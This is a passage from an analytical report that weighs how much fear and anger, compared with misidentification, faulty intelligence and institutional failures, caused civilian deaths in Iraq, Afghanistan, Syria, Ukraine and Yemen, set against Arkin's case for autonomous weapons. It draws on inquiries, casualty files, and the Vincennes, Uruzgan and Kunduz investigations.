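| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 36% | 59% |
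| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one | 44% | 42% | 64% |

The share who had seen a comrade brutalise a civilian also fell, from 9 to 3 per cent. The drop in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance, and the share who said their unit ignored the rules of engagement hardly changed.

The study had no control group, and the researchers could not follow individual soldiers because the surveys were anonymous. Soldiers whose sergeant has just told them that abuse is unacceptable may commit less of it, or may only admit to less. But two details suggest that behaviour did improve. Across the whole 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse, so the figures should have risen over time. The second group had also seen more dead Americans and fired their weapons more often than the first. If the improvement was even partly real, abuse fell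 while the reasons for anger grew. What leaders tell soldiers seems to affect how much they take out their anger on civilians.

### Haditha

The killings at Haditha, in western Iraq, look like the clearest case of rage. On 19 November 2005 a roadside bomb killed Lance Corporal Miguel Terrazas, a US Marine. Over the next few hours other Marines from his company killed 24 Iraqis. Five were men from a car that had stopped nearby. The others, including women and small children, died in or around their homes. The Marine Corps first announced that the bomb had killed fifteen civilians and that the rest of the dead were insurgents.

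Investigators never concluded that revenge explained the killings. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Ware, who presided over pre-trial hearings, thought the evidence too weak to prove murder in the houses. He concluded that one lance corporal had fired largely on instinct, as he had been trained to do when clearing a room. Major General Eldon Bargewell, who investigated how the Marines had reported the deaths, criticised the chain of command. He found no organised cover-up, but concluded that no commander had wanted to investigate the killings and that officers spoke of Iraqi deaths as a normal result of operations.

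The Marine Corps charged eight men, but no court convicted anyone of killing. The Corps later dropped the charges against five, and a court martial acquitted a sixth. In 2008 a military judge dismissed the charges against a seventh, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Chessani, because of unlawful command influence, meaning improper interference in a case from within the chain of command. The squad leader, Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty in 2012 to negligent dereliction of duty and admitted having told his men to shoot first and ask questions later.

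How much a machine would have helped depends on which account is right. If the Marines were avenging a friend, replacing them with machines would have removed the cause. If Ware was right about the houses, the Marines were carrying out a drill that treated everybody inside as hostile. A robot programmed with the same drill would have gone through the same rooms in the same way, even if no Marine had been killed beforehand.

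### Planted weapons in Afghanistan

Rage explains much less of the killing described in Australia's inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, published his report for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force in November 2020. He found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans in 23 incidents, and that 25 current or former members of the Defence Force had taken part, some as accessories. Credible information is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, but he stressed that none of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. The victims were prisoners, or people who the soldiers knew or should have known were not fighting.

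According to Brereton, some patrol commanders ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Patrols carried spare weapons or radios, called "throwdowns", to place beside bodies for the photographs. He put most of the blame on the patrol commanders, typically corporals and sergeants, and on a culture that treated them as beyond question. Rivalry between the Special Air Service Regiment and the commandos made matters worse. He found no evidence that senior officers knew of the killings, but he thought they bore moral responsibility for what happened under their command.

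A soldier who packs a spare weapon before a mission, to plant on a body, has already thought about what he may do. Anger or contempt may have helped create units like his over years of deployments, but a sudden loss of self-control does not explain the planning. Automated targeting would remove the nervous recruit whom Brereton describes, since a machine needs no initiation, but it would leave in place the commander who wants a higher kill count than the neighbouring unit.

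An inquiry is examining similar allegations against British special forces in the same war, but it has not reached its conclusions. It covers raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013 in which soldiers of the Special Air Service (SAS) set out to detain suspected insurgents. The central allegation, which the inquiry's lawyer described at its opening hearings, is that special forces had a policy of killing Afghan men and boys on night raids if they considered them old enough to fight, even when the victims posed no threat (The Irish News, 2023). He added that, by some accounts, Afghan partner units had refused to serve alongside the British.

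In one of the raids, at Loy Bagh in Helmand province in October 2012, a soldier shot dead a boy of 12 and three teenagers aged 14, 16 and 18. Their families say they were unarmed and drinking tea. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that military police referred the soldier to prosecutors on suspicion of murder, but prosecutors found too little evidence to charge him. A wider police investigation, Operation Northmoor, examined 675 allegations from Afghanistan and closed in 2019 without sending any cases to prosecutors. A former chief constable who reviewed it for the inquiry called the closure "inappropriate and premature".

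The newest evidence is a set of photographs from the scenes of two raids, which the inquiry first showed in public in November 2026. Several of the dead are lying in beds with what appear to be gunshot wounds to the head, some with their heads still on pillows. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed the BBC's account of the hearing. The inquiry's lawyer said the pictures seemed to contradict the SAS version of events, and that further analysis might establish whether the victims had been asleep. An unnamed investigator told the BBC that the bullet marks were too low on the walls to fit the soldiers' account.

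Forensic experts are now comparing such photographs with the official reports of the raids. According to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026), they are also checking whether the same rifle appears beside bodies on different raids, which would suggest that soldiers were planting it. If the allegations are true, these killings had more to do with a unit's policy and its confidence that nobody would stop it than with panic or grief, since a soldier has little to fear from a person asleep in bed.

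### Records that nobody acted on

The British evidence is also relevant to Arkin's hope that robots would watch soldiers and report their crimes. Some people inside British special forces doubted the official accounts at the time and told others so, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025). Investigators have also found about 10,000 photographs from the disputed raids, according to Overton's *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026).

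No one had both the power and the wish to use this material. The inquiry is examining an allegation that somebody erased a special forces server to obstruct the military police. The Ministry of Defence had said that no back-up drives existed, but investigators later seized some from special forces premises. In September 2026 the ministry admitted a "regrettable failure" after the discovery of 97 million files (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits 'regrettable failure' after 97 million files found*). A military police investigator has also accused senior officers of obstructing the original murder inquiry.

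An armed robot would produce a more complete record than a soldier with a camera, and it would not lie to protect a friend. But the armed force using the robot would keep the logs on its own server.

### Obedience and the habits of the group

*The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), combined research in psychology with surveys from countries at war and interviews with fighters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and Congo-Brazzaville. It found that most fighters knew the basic rules of war and agreed with them in principle. It attributed violations mainly to obedience to authority, conformity with the group and "moral disengagement", in which people suspend their own standards without giving them up. Fighters told themselves that the enemy had done worse, that the victims were hardly human, or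 that whoever gave the order was responsible.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that people who had suffered humiliation or trauma in a war were more likely to commit violations themselves, at least in the short term. But they attributed violations mainly to social causes, not emotion, and they advised armies to rely on clear orders, training and reliable punishment rather than on persuading each soldier to be a better person.

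*The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) partly disagreed. It drew on research into the Australian and Philippine armies and armed groups in Mali, Colombia and South Sudan, and found that restraint lasted better when fighters had made it part of their identity than when they merely knew the law. It also paid more attention to informal influences, such as the jokes, initiation rituals and marching songs that teach newcomers what a unit really values. Brereton's report describes the same process working against restraint, with a sergeant initiating a recruit into murder.

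These studies rely heavily on what fighters say about themselves, and they may overstate obedience because "I was following orders" is a more comfortable answer than "I was angry". The point about groups is harder to dismiss because stress alone does not explain why two units can go through similar fighting and treat civilians very differently.

### Hunting civilians by drone around Kherson

In the inquiries discussed so far, the killers were within a few metres of their victims, but around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, they have been kilometres away. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had been attacking civilians on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro river since July 2024. They dropped explosives on people who were walking, cycling or driving, and also attacked ambulances. Live video from the drones showed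 the operators whom they were following. Videos of the attacks appeared on Russian Telegram channels, sometimes with threats to the remaining residents.

The commission concluded that these attacks were war crimes. It also concluded that they were the crime against humanity of murder, because they were systematic and followed a coordinated policy. It had counted almost 150 civilian deaths by then. In October 2025 it described similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the front and put the death toll at over 200.

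Both sides in Ukraine hunt for drone crews, but a cyclist in Kherson could not threaten the person flying the drone, so operators had no need to make snap decisions in self-defence. They also had a good view of the target. On Arkin's account, removing the need for self-protection and improving the sensors should both reduce crimes. In Kherson, the better view helped operators find and chase civilians.

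The gloating captions suggest that the operators felt hatred or enjoyment. A person steered each drone, so these were not autonomous weapons. An autonomous drone might not have attacked these targets, but only if the command behind the attacks had allowed that restraint. Cheap drones made the policy easier to carry out, because a small number of operators could pursue individuals street by street without sending a soldier across the river.

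### Why these sources cannot give emotion's share of the deaths

A criminal inquiry usually begins with an allegation that soldiers killed on purpose. Investigators then look for evidence of intent, and the cases that become famous are those in which they find it. Bombing the wrong house by mistake seldom leads to a criminal inquiry. Reading only these inquiries therefore gives the impression that civilians die mainly because soldiers want to kill them.

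Suppose that 1,000 civilians die in a war. Soldiers murder 60 of them, 20 in a rage and 40 in cold blood, and the other 940 die by mistake or as collateral damage. A perfect set of criminal inquiries would show that rage caused a third of the murders, but not that those 20 murders were only 2 per cent of all the deaths.

The bias can also hide the role of emotion. If a frightened gunner caused some of the 940 deaths by firing too early, no criminal inquiry would examine them. Criminal inquiries also miss many murders. Overton reports that most of the SAS personnel approached by the British inquiry refused to answer its questions. Planned killings may be easier to conceal than a massacre in daylight, or they may be easier to detect because the same planted rifle appears too often. Nobody knows which, so even the share of murders committed in rage rather than by calculation is uncertain.

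Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach soldiers who are not under suspicion. But MHAT IV counted the people who admitted to certain acts, not their victims, so a soldier who kicked one man counted the same as a soldier who kicked twenty. It also did not link any answer to a death. A doubling of the risk of vandalism or assault among angry soldiers therefore cannot be converted into a share of civilian deaths, especially in a war where much of the killing comes from bombs and artillery, whose crews the survey was not designed to study.

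The evidence is good enough to say that anger and loss make abuse by ground troops more likely, and that some of the worst known crimes did not depend on either. To find out how many civilians die because someone was afraid or angry, researchers would have to start from the deaths, including those nobody suspected were crimes.

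## What reviews of many casualty investigations found

CNA's analysts studied incidents that caused civilian casualties, whether or not anyone suspected a crime. They reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, data stored in combat systems and press accounts, then compared incidents to see which causes recurred. In Afghanistan they depended on a spreadsheet that the international force had begun to keep in late 2008, at first to rebut outside allegations, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. It listed the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of casualties for each incident. CNA began searching these and other records for causes in 2009, while the war was still going on. Its collection of roughly 2,000 incidents also includes some from the Saudi-led coalition's air war in Yemen.

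### Mistaken targets in Afghanistan

In a report on autonomous weapons, CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski write that misidentification happened "about half the time", which seems to refer to half of the incidents rather than half of the casualties. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause in Afghanistan. None of the three publishes the table behind the figure, and all three draw on the same research, so they do not independently confirm one another.

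The typical mistake was a shooting or air strike in self-defence against people who seemed about to attack. On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an outpost in the mountains of Kunar province saw several people digging and moving rocks near a position from which insurgents had attacked them before. Insurgents had attacked every day of the previous week, and the soldiers expected another attack that day. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls aged 6 to 17 who were cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. One girl died and four were wounded.

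The soldiers had good reason to be afraid, but CNA does not describe what they felt. After a week of daily attacks, a calm observer would also have expected another, and could have made the same mistake without knowing what Afghan girls use their headscarves for. In another case, a few minutes after a firefight, snipers killed a man who climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. Afghan police with the snipers realised that he was a local farmer. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis notes that operations alongside Afghan forces tended to harm fewer civilians than those that international forces carried out alone. This was probably in part because Afghans could tell what was normal.

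### Harm that nobody expected

Lewis and Ilachinski report that most of the collateral damage was unexpected, but they do not give the exact share. They say the attackers' estimates failed because each described one moment, and forces had no standard way to check whether anything had changed before the strike. The estimates also relied on a statistical model of where people normally are. War disrupts those patterns, and nobody corrected the model using actual results. Planners sometimes assumed that civilians had fled when families were hiding indoors.

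Soldiers also read orders narrowly. In 2009 the commander in Afghanistan told his forces to limit air strikes on residential compounds and other places where strikes were likely to kill civilians. His forces became more careful with compounds but still bombed gatherings of people in the open. Other strikes began in self-defence and continued after the danger was over, without the approval that an offensive strike required. Fear may explain the first bomb in such a strike, but it explains the later ones less well.

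Some journalists accused US forces of "double taps", in which a second strike deliberately hits people who come to help. Lewis and Ilachinski found that crews struck again because the first strike had not achieved its purpose, and that they had not properly estimated who might be near the target by then. Records from the later war in Iraq and Syria suggest that crews sometimes struck again because they saw people running towards a bombed building and assumed they were fighters.

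### Checkpoints and convoys in Iraq

Fear probably mattered most at checkpoints and around convoys in Iraq. Shootings there were the main way US forces harmed civilians during the insurgency. They caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, about eight times the highest figure for Afghanistan over a similar period. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis warns against reading too much into the comparison, because the two countries differed in traffic, roads and troop locations.

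A soldier at a checkpoint had to decide quickly whether to fire. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in about seven seconds, and a soldier who waited too long to fire on a car bomb would die. The best evidence of fear in any of CNA's reviews is that soldiers tended to fire from farther away than self-defence required. This evidence is not conclusive, because calm troops would also fire early if they had orders to keep cars at a certain distance.

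Soldiers also had few other ways to stop a car. The US headquarters in Iraq later named the lack of non-lethal equipment, and of training in its use, as key deficiencies. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a soldier who fired a warning flare at an approaching car, which kept coming. He noticed that the air was hazy, decided he had time for a second flare, and fired it. The driver saw that one and stopped. This soldier faced the same threat as those who shot, but he had another flare and considered that haze might have hidden the first.

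These shootings support Arkin's argument better than any other large group of incidents. But a machine that let the cars come closer would still have needed a signal that Iraqi drivers could see and understand.

### 1,311 files from the air war against ISIS

When US forces went back to war in Iraq in 2014 and extended the campaign to Syria, they fought the Islamic State (ISIS) mainly from the air. Crews and planners were often far from the people they attacked, so this war shows what happens when most attackers are not in danger.

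*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of alleged civilian casualties, out of at least 2,866. Khan was reporting for The New York Times, which had obtained the records through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The assessments cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 allegations credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites, they found both the exact place the bomb had hit and people who had been there.

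| Factor | Credible cases in the files | Casualties in the files | Visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | not given | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | about a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three quarters |
| Secondary explosions | not given | nearly a third | not given | half |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon was fired | more than half | 10% | not given | not given |

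The last column adds up to more than 100 per cent because several things can go wrong in one strike. A crew may fail to notice a family in a building and also not know that the building contains explosives, as in the Jadida district of Mosul in March 2017. US aircraft attacked two snipers on a roof there, and the building collapsed on the people sheltering below. The US military acknowledged 105 civilian deaths, including four in the house next door.

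The cause that looks most important depends on whether we count strikes or people. More than half of the credible files describe one or two civilians who walked or drove into the area after the crew had fired. Officials often treat such deaths as unavoidable, and some crews did try to avoid them. Before a strike in Mosul killed a man pushing a cart, the operators had called off two shots because civilians had come into view. A wider camera angle or a second drone would have prevented some of these deaths. But these incidents together account for only a tenth of the casualties in the files, so software that only warned of approaching pedestrians could prevent harm in many incidents without preventing most of the casualties.

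Most of the casualties at the visited sites came from strikes in which the military had not realised that civilians were there. Drones were scarce, particularly during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, and analysts sometimes checked an area for as little as 11 seconds. Aerial video did not show people inside buildings, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins over market stalls. Planners also misunderstood how people behave under bombardment. Some wrote that civilians would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours crowded into one house for safety. As Hathaway and Khan point out, the coalition and its allies had told Mosul residents to stay indoors, which made a quick scan less likely to find them.

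### Bags of cotton and a six-month-old report

Several of the files show confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. In November 2016, a US special operations task force was looking for an ISIS explosives factory north of Raqqa. Its operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of home-made bombs. They struck a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which seemed to prove that it had carried explosives. They used that evidence to get approval to bomb three buildings.

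The later review found no ammonium nitrate. The apparent explosions were the first blast reflecting off a nearby building. One of the people who had run from the compound was a child, and six months of images suggested that the place was a cotton gin. The military acknowledged two civilian deaths, while Khan puts the toll at nine. The reviewers did not recommend a full investigation because they expected to learn nothing new from it.

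In other cases the information was old. In March 2017 US planners approved strikes on four targets in Tabqa, a Syrian town that allied forces were about to attack. Hathaway and Khan examined the review of those strikes. The only evidence that one building was an ISIS headquarters was a report, almost six months old, that an ISIS security chief had been there. The intelligence package included a warning that the evidence was insufficient. The evidence on a supposed weapons factory was 10 and 28 months old, and showed that the building had been a bakery and food distribution centre. A supposed police station had been a fire station. The military acknowledged ten deaths at two of the targets. It rejected the allegations about the bakery and the fire station for lack of evidence, although it had no video of the strike on the fire station and only two minutes of video of the bakery, partly hidden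 by smoke.

Sometimes the planners had the right information and did not act on it. In March 2016 they saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul, but decided that the children were only passing through and that a strike at night would be safe. One woman at the meeting disagreed, because local custom about where children may play suggested that they lived there. The strike went ahead, and the military later found it credible that ten children had died. In early 2017, planners stopped a strike on a house they thought ISIS fighters slept in after someone spotted three children on the roof. By the next day the house was listed in the file as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that they could hit without asking a higher authority, and the strike went ahead. Reporters found that it had killed twelve civilians, and that a house across the street where ISIS fighters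 had slept was undamaged.

The planners had already seen these children, so better cameras would not have saved them. Hathaway and Khan estimate that at least a quarter of all the casualties occurred in strikes that raised questions about how planners weighed expected civilian harm against military gain.

### The estimate at Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, coalition aircraft bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Apartment houses surrounded the industrial district, but the planners expected no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. They did not know that displaced families who could not afford rent were living around the factory. The bombs set off the explosives inside, and the shock wave was visible more than 230 metres away. US investigators concluded that the strike had killed as many as 70 civilians and destroyed 111 buildings.

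US planners had chosen the target, but the Dutch air force dropped the bombs, and the Netherlands only carried out strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent "hours working and reworking this target" to get an acceptable estimate, and that this was standard practice in the campaign. If the predicted toll was too high, commanders asked for weapons with a smaller blast. This lowered the estimate by reducing the expected effect of the bombs, but not the expected effect of any explosives they might set off.

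Hathaway and Khan argue that this way of working lets everyone feel blameless. Targeting staff can blame commanders for demanding a low number, and commanders can say that they relied on the number they were given. The Dutch defence minister tried to suppress the investigation's findings, and parliament held a special hearing when they came out. In at least half of the strikes with secondary explosions at the sites Khan's team visited, the target was, as at Hawija, the kind of place that planners could have expected to explode.

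### How the US military investigates its own strikes

The command that had approved a strike often assessed the casualties too. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the scene once and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mainly on video that crews had recorded to check whether the strike had destroyed its target. The video was often too short to show anyone being carried out of the rubble. An analyst who recorded such video told Khan that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else".

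Investigators visited the site slightly more often in an earlier set of investigations. *In Search of Answers*, a study by Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, examined 228 US military investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in 16 per cent of them, The Intercept (2020) reported. The US had far more troops on the ground for most of that period, which probably made visits easier. These were also formal investigations, whereas fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases in Khan's files led to a full one. The researchers wrote in War on the Rocks that the effort officers put into the investigations varied.

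Poor investigations produce low counts. Where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground, the military's death tolls roughly matched theirs. Elsewhere, Khan's team found nearly twice as many casualties as the military had accepted. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* reports a wider gap for the first two years of the campaign. The official count was 152 deaths, while Airwars counted at least 1,500 casualties, which may include the injured.

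The strikes in Yemen in 2025 suggest that outsiders still learn little about causes. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that three air strikes there in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* puts the toll at 80 dead in the port of Ras Isa and 68 near Saada, where the bombs hit a migrant detention centre. (Its text gives 47 dead and 68 injured for Saada, but the reverse fits its own totals.)

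The report gives no cause for any of the three strikes. It describes each in nearly the same words, as an attack on a "declared hostile force" in a contested area where the unit involved could not visit the site or interview witnesses. Yet the Pentagon's 2023 instruction lists identifying and documenting causes as one of the six purposes of such assessments. The causes may appear in the assessments themselves, which are not public.

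Without them, outsiders cannot tell which mechanism caused the harm. Most of the dead at Ras Isa were port staff, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If the planners knew that people were working there when they attacked, they anticipated the harm, and the strike's lawfulness depends on whether it was proportionate. If they thought the port was empty, they failed to detect civilians. At Saada, they may have mistaken the detention centre for a military building, or known what it was and believed that fighters were using it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for war crimes investigations into both attacks.

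The number of civilians killed in Yemen is also uncertain. Airwars counted at least 224 in the seven-week campaign of 2025. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) counted 213 over the longer period from December 2023 to May 2025. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 further incidents in February 2026. Even so, the US is one of very few countries whose military publishes such figures.

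### Why 4 per cent, 17 per cent and a half can all be reported

Misidentification accounts for 4 per cent of credible cases in the military's files, 17 per cent at the sites Khan visited, and, according to CNA, about half of the harm in Afghanistan. These figures come from different wars. In Afghanistan, soldiers on the ground often fired or called in aircraft because somebody nearby looked threatening. In the war against ISIS, aircraft bombed buildings in cities where fighters lived among families, so we should expect a larger share of the dead to be bystanders near a real target.

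The researchers also classified cases differently. In July 2016 US forces bombed what they thought were three ISIS staging areas at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. Their own investigation later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among the dead. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering and had killed more than 120 of them. Survivors said there was no sign that ISIS had been near the houses. Khan treats Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but if the survivors are right, it would be a misidentification under CNA's scheme, because there was no military target. The task force still considered the cotton gin a lawful target because ISIS profited from Syrian cotton, and on that view the case would move the other way, from misidentification to collateral damage.

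The military's methods lower its figure further. Video can show a man with a cart walking towards a target, but not that the people inside a building were farmers. If nobody visits the site, the farmers stay in the records as dead fighters. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, Lewis and a colleague wrote that one should expect "a systematic undercounting of misidentifications" when there are few troops on the ground. A former senior official told Khan that people inside the military "would almost never know" that they had hit the wrong target.

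Chance also affects these shares, since 17 per cent of 35 sites is only six incidents. If the sites were a random sample, six out of 35 would be consistent with a true share of about 8 to 33 per cent. That range excludes both 4 per cent and 50 per cent, so chance alone does not explain the differences. But the sites were not a random sample, because reporters needed to find a crater and survivors. The shares of casualties are even less certain, because a single strike like Tokhar can change them greatly.

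The 4 per cent is the least trustworthy of the three figures. CNA's figure of half is a reasonable estimate for a war with many troops on the ground. Khan's 17 per cent, which accounts for nearly a third of the casualties, is a rough estimate for a war fought mostly from the air. Neither is evidence about the Russian, Israeli or Saudi air forces. In both wars, though, most of the accidental harm that researchers could trace began when attackers were wrong about who was at the target or did not know that civilians were near it.

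### Emotion in records that do not ask about it

None of these reviews has a category for fear, anger or excitement, and the Pentagon's forms had no boxes for specific causes. Emotion's absence from the tables is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

Signs of emotion appear occasionally. Khan describes a chat log in which soldiers watching a screen seemed gleeful about firing into an area "poppin" with ISIS fighters and did not notice the children there. Their apparent glee is closer to the pleasure in killing on Arkin's list than to fear.

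Planned strikes also went wrong, which is the better evidence against emotion as the main cause. At the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in those against a threat that had just appeared. If fear caused most of these mistakes, people with weeks to prepare should have made far fewer. Six incidents are too few to settle the question, but Tabqa and Hawija support the same conclusion, because the planners there had plenty of time and the mistakes were in the intelligence and the calculations.

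However, crews carried out most strikes in the campaign without advance planning, finding and attacking targets within minutes or hours, often to help allied troops under fire. In January 2017, an American drone strike killed eight civilians in a building in east Mosul. The drone crew, in no danger itself, was supporting Iraqi soldiers who were at risk 120 metres from the fighting.

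## Five investigations followed step by step

Casualty files sorted by mechanism rarely show what the people involved saw, what they thought it meant, or when they lost track of correct information. Official inquiries and long press reconstructions show this for a few attacks. The best-documented cases are American, and they became famous partly because the victims were so obviously civilians. These cases are better evidence of how errors happen than of how often they happen.

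### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. This case supports Arkin's argument better than any other, because the ship's computers recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly while sailors under great stress misreported it.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and the sailor who looked for it in the airline timetable missed it. His equipment then picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left the equipment trained on the airport while the airliner flew on. The crew broadcast warnings, some of them on a military frequency that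 an airliner could not receive, and got no answer. Several people in the control room then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although according to the ship's own recordings it had been climbing since take-off. Captain William Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, and he fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at about 13,500 feet.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. He thought stress and fixation on the task had probably played a major part in the incident. One sailor who relayed information to the captain seemed to have distorted it in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". This is the scenario fulfilment that Arkin hopes to design out. The crew had good reason to be tense. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and Rogers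 was turning so hard that loose equipment fell off the desks. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark, whose crew never fired at it.

Another American frigate, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from nearby. Its captain, David Carlson, wrote the following year that he had judged it no threat. Carlson was not in the gun battle, so the contrast between the two ships is some evidence that the fighting impaired judgement on the Vincennes. It is only one comparison, though, and the captains may also have differed in temperament.

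At least part of the false descent has a less emotional explanation. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters*, point out that the American ships had at first given the airliner two different track numbers. The system kept one for the airliner and gave the other to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have got accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner. The large screens did not show altitude, and the smaller ones showed only the current figure, so an operator had to remember the previous reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

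Software could easily have shown the trend with an arrow beside the track. That might well have saved the airliner, whether stress or a reused track number caused the error. Rogers would still not have known about the late departure, and the stray signal would have gone uncorrected. He would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him from a military airfield and ignoring his warnings. Panic would not have affected a machine with authority to fire, but its designers could quite reasonably have programmed it to treat such an aircraft as hostile.

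### Uruzgan, 2010

A drone crew watching from another continent should have done much better than the crew of the Vincennes if fear was the main problem there. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours. American special forces and Afghan soldiers were on the ground nearby, and intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The people in the vehicles were shopkeepers, students, patients on their way to a doctor, and families with children.

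In *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy*, Cloud (2011) reconstructed the morning from a transcript of the crew's conversations. The crew were looking for rifles from the start. When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The crew doubted it, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. By the time the ground commander had asked how old the children were and received an answer, they were being described as teenagers.

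The vehicles then turned away from the American position. This should have raised doubts about whether the convoy was going to attack, but the Americans took the turn for an attempt to outflank them. Two helicopters destroyed the vehicles with missiles and rockets. The US counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys of three and four.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the commander in Afghanistan, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the drone crew, which had deprived the ground commander of vital information. He also criticised the command posts that should have checked what the crew told them. Six officers received reprimands or milder rebukes.

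The crew in Nevada were in no physical danger, so self-preservation does not explain what they saw. But they were not calm, because they wanted to protect the soldiers on the ground and, judging by the transcript, seem to have been keen to get a strike. The ground commander had more reason to be afraid because he expected an attack, but his information about the convoy came from the crew. This was scenario fulfilment with little of the usual fear, and it lasted hours rather than minutes.

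Removing the crew's eagerness would have helped. A program that counted people and estimated their heights could have supported the analysts in Florida, and the crew could not have dismissed its output as softness. But the same program might also have marked sticks and bundles as possible rifles, which the crew would have welcomed because they were already looking for rifles. Much depends on how the software reports its uncertainty. It may give "possible child" and "possible rifle" the same score, and the crew had already shown that they were more inclined to believe "possible rifle".

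The ground commander never saw the analysts' doubts in their own words, only a version relayed by people who disagreed with the analysts. A simpler aid that showed him the original message might have done more, and it would not have needed to recognise anything.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted version of its investigation report in April 2016. The report described a chain of human errors made worse by failures of procedure and equipment.

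The crew took off more than an hour early because they had heard that troops were in danger. They had no proper briefing, and nobody had loaded the no-strike list of protected sites for Kunduz, which included the hospital. On the way, the aircraft lost the link it needed to receive updates and send video. The crew then believed that somebody had fired a missile at them, so they moved further from the city, and their sensors were less accurate at that distance.

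Afghan forces wanted the crew to attack a building of the Afghan intelligence service that the Taliban had captured. When the crew entered its coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an empty field. They looked for a building that fitted the verbal description and chose the hospital, roughly 400 metres from the real target. When the aircraft later returned to its original position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target because it looked right to them.

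About a minute before opening fire, the aircrew sent the coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital. The ground commander, who had cleared the attack, could not see either building. MSF reached American officers by telephone about 12 minutes after the firing began, and the officers took about 18 more minutes to stop it.

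Stress contributed more here than in Uruzgan. The troops on the ground had been fighting for days, and Central Command listed fatigue among the causes. The missile scare started the trouble with the sensors. But even a well-rested crew could have hit the wrong building with the list missing, the data link broken and the coordinates leading to a field.

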